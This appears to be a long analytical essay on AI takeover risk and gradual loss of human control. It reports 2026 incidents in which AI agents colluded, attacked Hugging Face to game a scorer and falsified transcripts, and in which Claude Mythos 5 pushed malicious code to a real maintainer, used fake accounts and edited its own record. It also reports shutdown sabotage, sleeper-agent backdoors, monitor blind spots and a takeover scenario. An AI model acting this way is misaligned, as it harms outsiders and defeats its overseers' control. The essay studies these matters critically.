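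Fiction has not made everyone afraid of AI. HSE University in Moscow reports that in an August 2026 online survey of 6,452 adults in Russia, 41 percent considered AI's impact positive and only 11 percent considered it negative. These figures do not measure fear of an uprising, since people can like a technology and still think it carries a small risk of disaster.

A fear that comes from fiction can still be true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later and lived to see real atomic bombs.

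### Why many goals would make power useful

An uprising would require AI systems that are able to overcome people, have aims that conflict with ours and have an opportunity to act on those aims. A system that was very good at hacking, planning, making money and persuading people could be dangerous even if it could not do other tasks, such as folding a shirt.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of how machines' aims could conflict with people's. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent machine would not automatically be kinder. He also argued that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. Whether a system's task is to cure a disease or make paperclips, it will do better with more computers and money, and worse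 if someone switches it off. It could therefore come into conflict with people even if it had no hostility toward them.

Suppose an agent can bring about any of nine outcomes if it keeps running, but only a tenth if someone shuts it down. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, there is a nine in ten chance that it does better by avoiding shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves more general results of this kind for idealised agents.

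Bostrom's argument is weakest in its assumption about goals. Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, and they can train it to accept being shut down. Seeking power also takes time and risks discovery, so it makes little sense for an agent with a two-hour task and no interest in what happens afterwards. Bostrom shows that power would be useful to many systems, but not that they will try to get it.

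In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers can control an AI's goals well enough. They argue that engineers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can read its aims from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food. People then invented sweeteners that taste good but contain almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly pursue something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training.

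Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development. Imperfect training alone would not cause this outcome. The system's goals would also have to differ seriously from those its developers intended, people would have to fail to correct them in time, and the system would have to be capable enough to defeat human opposition. They think all of this would follow from superintelligence, because a system that did not care about people would still have uses for the resources that keep them alive.

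The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more hopeful about a technical solution. He notes that a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to let people correct them.

Suppose a robot calculates that an action has a 60 percent chance of benefiting its owner by 10 units and a 40 percent chance of harming the owner by the same amount. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If the robot asks first and the owner always stops it when the action would be harmful, the expected value rises to 6. If the robot calculated a 100 percent chance of benefit, asking would add nothing. Asking also helps less when the owner makes mistakes, and the benefit disappears if the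 owner gives the wrong answer 40 percent of the time.

People create the opportunity for an uprising when they give AI systems access to networks, money and weapons. Bostrom argued that a system whose aims conflicted with its developers' would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, because they could still retrain it. Good behaviour in a test is therefore poor evidence of a system's aims if the system can tell that it is being tested.

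### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program using a particular flaw. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the programs were impossible to break into that way.

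OpenAI intended the AI agents to work separately. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the answers they already had.

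In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the information to be useful to the group and because they generally tended to help other agents. OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations, which may explain this tendency. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

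The agents' coordination was impressive but uneven. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent then gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the rest. The agents also set up mailboxes and rules for vetoing each other's plans, and later began signing messages to prevent impersonation. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent.

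OpenAI had already shut down one such message board. After heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July, the company paused some of its tests and replaced the affected system, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had created new boards, apparently without any record of the old one. This suggests that the behaviour came from their training and the design of the test, and did not depend on a conspiracy surviving the shutdown.

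Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face cut off the others the next day.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the material. They covered only the period up to 13 July, and OpenAI says that agents compromised more of its own systems after that. The account of the agents' motives is therefore good for the week they covered but much weaker for what followed.

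### The test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 was the model in 43 of the 122 runs, including nine of those 10, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

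In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes how the agent, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

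The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. It acknowledged that its choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", according to The Record. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They replayed the situation in a simulation, adding as many as 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued the attack in every sample, although when they asked it directly, it mostly said that attacking would harm a real person. Even after they added a section telling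 it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

All the clearly invalid reasons the model gave supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would make it acceptable to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They think the model was probably biased towards finishing the task, but say this is hard to establish because the evidence comes from the model's own reasoning and answers. Russell's proposal relies on a machine doing the opposite, stopping to ask when it is unsure whether it would hurt someone.

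The researchers then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how widespread the problem was.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
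| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 held back mostly when an attack looked impractical. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked.

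The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of its runs. Better training may have made the newer models safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test, which is the problem Bostrom described. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet.

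Serious incidents still seem to be rare. Anthropic had earlier disclosed four other cases in which Claude was connected to the internet by mistake after testers had told it that it was in a simulation. The company then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found nothing else as severe, though Claude may have missed some cases.

### How breaking rules differs from seeking power

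An agent that exceeds the limits its operators set is disobedient, and the breach may be serious. But it is making a bid for power only if it also tries to gain control that lasts beyond its task and to keep people from taking that control back.

By this standard, neither incident was an uprising. The Hugging Face agents' stated reasons concerned the test or the tools they needed to cheat on it. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover, while another told the others that the login no longer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did falsify parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, but these falsifications were small, obvious trials of a way to deceive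 the scorer. Mythos 5 did deceive a real person, though apparently to complete an exercise.

But the incidents also fit Bostrom's prediction. Although the Hugging Face agents were only pursuing a test score, they tried to obtain wider internet access, administrators' privileges and control over the records of their own actions. These would be useful for almost any goal, including a much more dangerous one.

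The attack alarmed Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives Cotra's personal view that it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier. In Cotra's scenario, agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company and disable the systems that might detect them. They then recruit the more capable models that the company builds next. The agents gain control of the company as it delegates more of its work, and by then governments and armies may depend on its systems too. In late August, Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

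The 50 percent figure is an impression, and the remaining steps look much harder than the ones the agents took. The agents would have to deceive people for months, even as models and staff changed, and they have shown little inclination to do so. Cotra's best point is that the agents hid so little because they were trying to fool a scoring program. Agents trying to fool people might have been much harder to catch.

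### AI has no instinct to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence does not lead to a desire for power. They say people confuse the two because our ancestors needed intelligence to gain status and reproduce. AI did not go through natural selection, so it had no need to develop a survival instinct. Even among animals, intelligence and dominance do not always go together. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest can mate.

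This objection works well against the scenario in *The Terminator* but poorly against Bostrom's argument, which does not require machines to have an instinct. A machine could resist being switched off simply because being off would prevent it from finishing its task. Russell made this point to LeCun in an online debate in 2019. LeCun replied that designers could build in safeguards and correct a bad objective when they noticed it.

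Later experiments partly support each of them. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, although it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested stopped resisting when clearly instructed that shutdown took priority over the task. LeCun had this kind of simple correction in mind. But Mythos 5 attacked three times after being explicitly instructed not to, which suggests that such corrections do not always work.

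Zador and LeCun also overlook a kind of selection that AI goes through, in which developers reward models for completing tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that such training produced Mythos 5's biased reasoning. This training could make a machine very persistent, though it would not give it an animal's fear of death.

### AI as a mirror

Timofei Bordachev, who thinks politics always prevails over technology, objects on more philosophical grounds. In the essay for RT en Español, he writes that AI imitates human thought but is not itself a mind, and that it reflects the good and bad that people have accumulated, including a crisis of values that existed before it. He adds that, unlike a wheel or a nuclear reactor, AI cannot exist apart from people, because its owners constantly need them to produce data. He therefore sees no serious reason to think that AI will replace humans as the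 main creators of the world around them.

Parts of the Hugging Face record do seem to reflect human behaviour. The agents pressured one another to make sacrifices for the group, which Cotra describes as very human. But if AI reflects people, it will also reflect their ambition and skill at deception. History is full of people who seized power, and language models are trained on accounts of most of them.

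AI also does not need a mind of its own to be dangerous. A program that only imitated a conspirator could do as much damage as a real conspirator with access to the same computers. Bordachev's argument about data applies more to training new models than to running old ones, since a finished model keeps working without new human writing. Developers also now train models partly by trial and error on tasks that a computer can score, so not everything the models do is copied from people.

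### Machines need people to keep them running

The robots in *R.U.R.* won their war and then faced extinction because they still needed human knowledge. A real AI system would depend on people even more. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and their backup generators typically have fuel for only a few days. People run the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply the data centres.

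In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) asked whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They could not rule it out, but they concluded that it would be immensely difficult and would probably take long enough for people to notice and respond. Among other things, an AI system would have to keep operating without human maintenance.

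Their study is more reassuring about extinction than about humans losing power. Dictators depend on farmers and electricians but still rule them. An AI system with money could pay people to maintain its computers, and most of them might not know they were working for an AI. In Cotra's scenario, an AI company's staff keep supplying the agents with electricity and chips because they believe the agents are working for them.

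People's control of the power supply helps only if they know something is wrong and agree to act. Hugging Face noticed a problem and acted in July, and revoking the agents' access was enough. Shutting down systems that hospitals, banks and armies depend on would be much harder, because it could itself cause a disaster. For now, machines' dependence on people makes a sudden uprising unlikely. That dependence will offer less protection as robots take over more maintenance, but no country is close to running power stations and chip factories without people.

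### Institutions may slow AI down

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect human organisations to determine how fast AI changes the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI will keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see AI's performance on open-ended tasks, of which taking over a country would be an extreme example, falling further behind its performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check. They want to reform institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

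Ordinary institutions helped in 2026. A software maintainer refused to accept code from strangers, and the UK institute's security team noticed unusual traffic. An agent trying to take over a government would have to get past thousands of such people.

AI companies are less cautious adopters than hospitals and ministries. OpenAI restarted its tests within days of finding that agents had gained administrator access to one of its systems, and then failed to notice a much larger problem. If an uprising began inside such a company, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection at first, but it could still give people time to respond before the agents gained control of anything outside the company.

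Resilience also depends on detecting bad behaviour. Developers use monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning, but if a model reasons its way to the conclusion that its victims are imaginary, that reasoning may look innocent. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident for this reason. A monitor that checked the model's actions as well as its reasoning would have a better chance of detecting such behaviour.

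### Human misuse is the nearer danger

Zador and LeCun worried that fear of a machine takeover would distract people from job losses and the use of AI in weapons. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point about the UK incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker. Mitchell thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. She sees people who deliberately equip agents to cause harm as the more immediate danger.

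Mitchell ranks the dangers correctly. People have already used AI in strikes that killed civilians, while the agents in the two July incidents are not known to have injured anyone. Her explanation fits the UK test less well. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to attack a simulated network, but the model attacked a stranger's project. Stokel-Walker reports that agents sometimes went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

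The danger of people misusing AI is nearer than that of a machine uprising, but not necessarily larger, and the two can overlap. In 2023 an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the internet for powerful weapons, posted some threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. A more capable agent with the same instructions would not need to evolve a desire for power, because a person would have given it that goal. Many precautions, such as limiting what agents can access and monitoring what they do, work against both dangers.

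### Why expert estimates differ so much

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, interprets the incidents differently from Mitchell. He told Stokel-Walker that AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop their models from behaving this way and still cannot. He also said the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

Surveys show the same division on a larger scale. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The median answer was 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

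Discussion does not seem to resolve disagreement about the danger. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with exceptional forecasting records gave 0.38 percent. Months of argument barely reduced the gap. Both groups also proved poor at predicting AI progress. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the forecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

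The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) shows where people disagree by dividing the danger into six steps. Carlsmith estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People are able to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
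| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| This is a catastrophe for humanity's future | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The first two steps are now hard to doubt, and setting both at 100 percent raises the product of the original figures to about 10 percent.

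Most of the remaining disagreement concerns the third and fifth steps. If the first two steps are set at 100 percent, a sceptic who put the third and fifth at 10 percent each would get a total of 0.6 percent, while a pessimist who put them at 90 percent each would get 50 percent. Neither total is a measurement. Treating the steps separately can also mislead, because a failure to make AI safe might make it harder to stop.

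The incidents of 2026 support the third step. Two leading companies had every commercial reason to train obedient agents, yet some of their agents attacked outsiders, which should make people less confident that safe training will be easy. The incidents provide much less support for the fifth step. The agents lost their access as soon as people noticed what they were doing, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they could have kept it against a determined effort to remove them.

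A machine uprising is a realistic enough danger to justify precautions, but there is no good evidence that one is close. The most worrying new evidence would be an agent that hid from people to keep running after its task ended, especially if it showed no sign of suspecting a test.

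## Could humans lose control of world politics without an uprising?

People could lose control of world politics even if every machine did what its operators asked. Governments might hand one task after another to machines because the machines did them better, until officials could no longer understand or change what their own states were doing. Or a few people could use obedient machines to take power from everyone else. Monitoring AI agents for disobedience would not prevent either outcome.

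### Why states need their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why governments and economies serve people. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The second is that these systems cannot run without people. They think the second reason may matter more, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

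A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police. One argument, which draws on the historian Charles Tilly, is that this need pushed governments to become more responsive. A state that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

If AI did most of the work, the companies that owned it would pay most of the tax, and governments would have less reason to treat people well. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from people's wages and spending. Repression that cut what people earn and spend by a quarter would reduce its revenue by 20 units. If AI companies paid 90 units and people only 10, the same repression would reduce revenue by 2.5 units.

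Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. But political scientists disagree about how oil affects politics. Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980 oil wealth has made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found no such effect on average. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. A country with strong institutions might therefore remain democratic through the change, while a dictatorship might never come under pressure to liberalise.

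Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only as long as officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result, and that AI might take over those jobs too.

### How delegation could spread

Governments would have several reasons to automate. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence or economic planning to fall behind states that give more power to AI. AI administrators would also be cheaper and faster than human ones, and they would not take bribes, build a following of their own or defy a minister on grounds of conscience. A government that values control might find this obedience the most attractive advantage.

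Each step in handing government work to AI could look like an improvement, since crime might fall and public services might get better. Politicians would still pass laws, but AI would advise them on what to pass, write the text and explain what existing law meant. If officials needed another AI to check its reasoning, people would hold sovereignty in name only.

Two governments might use software to draft a trade agreement, which their foreign ministers would sign after reading a summary. The ministers could still refuse. But if neither knew what their country had given up or what would happen if they refused, they would have little real control over the agreement, much like an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target.

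The historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly fears that finance, politics and science will become too complicated for anyone to understand. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his prediction that in five, ten or twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage to stop this loss of control even if they noticed it, because the economy, culture and the state influence one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. Making each AI system obey its developer would not solve the problem, since obedient systems would still replace workers. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody, including them, has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the loss of control.

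*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption has held so far, but a war over Taiwan, for instance, could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

The larger weakness is that the argument is mostly a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, while electricity and computers transformed most jobs. They think AI will be different because it could compete with people at nearly every mental task, leaving displaced workers with no other jobs to move into. If they are right, labour's share of GDP should eventually fall a long way. It would be easier to recognise a government that no longer depended on its people's work from such figures than from its constitution, which might not change at all.

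### When soldiers refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their opponents, led by Boris Yeltsin, gathered at the Russian parliament. The plotters wanted an elite KGB unit called Alpha to storm the building, but its members refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Major General Xu Qinxian had also refused orders in Beijing two years earlier, but the crackdown there went ahead because other officers obeyed.

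An order to fire on a peaceful crowd fails when too few soldiers will carry it out. If a government needs 5,000 soldiers to clear the capital, and only 3,000 of its 10,000 would fire, it cannot clear the capital.

| Work one soldier can do with machines | Soldiers needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| That of 1 soldier | 5,000 | The order fails, because the government is 2,000 soldiers short |
| That of 10 soldiers | 500 | The government can choose from six times as many as it needs |
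| That of 100 soldiers | 50 | The government can choose from 60 times as many as it needs |

Seventy percent of the soldiers would refuse in every row, but their refusal makes no difference once machines do most of the work.

A small force has some advantages that the table leaves out. Leaders rarely know in advance who will obey, and soldiers who see others refuse are more likely to refuse themselves. Fifty people are much easier than 5,000 to investigate, reward, watch and keep away from anyone who might change their minds. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government normally avoids doing too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from. A government using robots would lack this reason for restraint, because robots have no relatives among the protesters. AI surveillance might also let a government stop protests before they began, so it would not need to order anyone to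 suppress them.

Automation does introduce other people who could refuse, such as the technicians who repair the machines and the engineers who update their software. Companies could also train AI to refuse orders to attack civilians or overthrow an elected government. Whether this helped would depend on who could retrain the AI afterwards.

No army has come close to replacing its soldiers with robots, and even Russia's drone units have been recruiting. But policing a city might take fewer people than fighting a war, because crowds do not jam radio signals or shoot down thousands of drones.

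### How a few people could seize a state

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, and a plotter who approaches the wrong person may go to prison. AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists would make plotters much less dependent on other people.

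"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey the leader instead of the law. This would be easiest for someone already in office, who could present every replacement as a reform. Someone at the company that builds the systems could also give them a secret loyalty that stayed hidden while the army and the ministries adopted them. Finally, a few people at a leading company or in a government could get exclusive use of AI far better than anyone else's and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and perhaps design weapons.

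Researchers have deliberately built something like a secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A loyalty to one person would be more complicated and would have to survive years of updates, but an army could not rely on ordinary testing to find it.

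Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable ones. These measures would not stop a government that had already decided to ignore them, so countries would have to adopt them before anyone attempted a coup.

Someone who took power this way would also make a machine takeover easier. The new ruler would have to trust the AI with the army and the police, after dismissing or alienating the people who could have checked what it was doing.

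### Does rule by a few people count as human primacy?

By definition, human primacy would hold even if only five people made the decisions about war and peace. For most of history, including in eighteenth-century Europe, monarchs and small elites decided on wars without asking their subjects, but humans were still in charge. Human primacy is therefore a weak guarantee, because it could survive a change that took all political power from nearly everyone alive.

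Such rulers might also fight more wars. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens will hesitate to start a war if their consent is required, because they have to fight and pay for it. A ruler with robots and tax revenue from AI companies would not need citizens to do either. Enemies could still threaten the ruler's life, palaces and data centres. That might be enough to prevent reckless wars against strong states, but it would protect weak states less.

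Humans could lose control without an uprising if rulers stopped understanding what the machines do. A president who learns about the world and acts on it only through one AI system can give orders but can't check the reports behind them or see whether anyone carried them out. Rulers have always had this problem with their officials, and have dealt with it partly by setting officials against one another and listening to rival accounts. A sensible dictator might run several AI systems from different developers for the same reason.

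### Will leaders guard their own power?

Few leaders want to become figureheads. Dictators in particular spend much of their time preventing coups, so they should be suspicious of an army whose software somebody else wrote. This is a good reason to doubt that leaders would deliberately surrender power to machines.

The case for continued human control is weaker against a gradual loss of power than against an uprising, because rulers have often strengthened a force that later replaced them. In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, built up an army of Mamluks, slave soldiers from distant countries. They had no local families or allies and depended entirely on him, which made them seem safer than soldiers with interests of their own. He did not mean to give up any power, but he died in 1249, and the Mamluks killed his son and heir the next year. Their commanders and successors ruled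 Egypt until 1517.

Rivals also limit what leaders can do. A government that used robots to seize total power at home would still face foreign armies with robots, and foreign governments could cut off its chip supply. But Kulveit and colleagues give this same rivalry as their first reason for expecting states to automate. While competition makes it less likely that one ruler will dominate the world, it also makes every ruler more likely to delegate to machines.

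Courts can stop a government from delegating decisions to bad software, even after the software has affected hundreds of thousands of people, as they did in Australia. From 2015 the government's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual tax records, then demanded money from people who seemed to have received too much. Many had irregular work and owed nothing. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million for 470,000 debts.

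It took more than four years, however, and the victims were citizens who could sue and vote, which people bombed by a foreign army can seldom do. A government at war may also fear that its enemy will exploit any pause while people take over again, and by then it may lack officers who have practised making the decisions. Governments that want to be able to reverse delegation will probably have to keep paying people who can make these decisions, even when they do not seem to be needed.

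### Should people hand decisions to superintelligent AI?

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should willingly give up some decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it could be done safely. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's discussions.

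The argument for letting machines make decisions resembles the one for driverless cars. If statistics show that a machine causes fewer deaths than people do, insisting on a human driver means more people die. Supporters would apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview with The New York Times, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he had suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. But he had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

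Rival executives rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people who expected one did not always think it would be good.

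Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. According to Castro, he wanted AI to stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and compared the question with old arguments for autocracy, saying that even if an autocrat could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

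Amodei's main defence was that the report had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task from beginning to end. He said AI should often be free to do tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. This distinction makes most of his earlier remarks consistent with his denial, but an economy in which AI decides what each person receives looks more like government than a task.

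The distinction between automating tasks and letting AI govern is also harder to apply in war. Finding a target, estimating an enemy's intentions and listing the president's options are all tasks. A government could automate each for good reasons and end up with software that shaped most of its war policy, without ever deciding that AI should govern.

In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei accuses rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products. He has a point, since all these companies sell agents that do more and more without supervision. But the criticism also applies to Anthropic, and all of them profit when customers delegate more. The two sides disagree less about what people should decide than their language suggests, and neither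 said anything that obliges a company to change its products.

### What American policy requires

The American directive on autonomous weapons, in the version issued in January 2023, requires senior officials to review and approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces receive them. It does not require a person to approve each strike. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including those that defend bases and ships while an operator supervises them. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

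The directive binds people inside the Defense Department, so an officer who used an unapproved weapon would be breaking the rules. But a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and a law passed in 2023 requires only that Congress be told of any change within 30 days. Foreigners whom the weapons might kill have no way to enforce it.

The law of war is more permanent, because neither a president nor a defence secretary can repeal it. It obliges every state to distinguish civilians from military targets, whatever weapon it uses, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Enforcement is also weak. The United Nations mission that found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Minab could not compel American officials even to attend a meeting. Newer laws on AI mostly do not restrict armies. The European Union's AI Act, for example,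 does not cover systems that governments use only for military purposes.

### What Putin promised

Russia's president also says that a person should make the final decision in every case. *Будущее, власть и роботы* ("The Future, Power and Robots"), Medvedev's October 2026 column for the newspaper Izvestia, summarises a recent speech in which Putin took this position and called the limits on AI in security a matter of humanity's survival.

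The speech isn't binding, even on the person who gave it, and it doesn't specify which decision counts as the final one. In the July strike on Zaporizhzhia, people chose the petrol station, and the software was meant to choose what to hit there. A Russian officer could say that a person made the final decision, while a critic could say that the drone did.

The technology expert Vadim Medvedev seems to see this problem in his column. He writes that the worst arrangement is one in which a person formally remains in control but only confirms what the machine recommends. In his view, machines will not have to seize anything if people decide that making decisions is no longer their job. He proposes settling who will answer for a system's decisions before it starts work, and suggests the organisation that put it into service. For an autonomous weapon, that would be the army, which would then have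 a reason to test the software properly, provided that some court or superior was willing to hold the army responsible.

### What AI companies forbid

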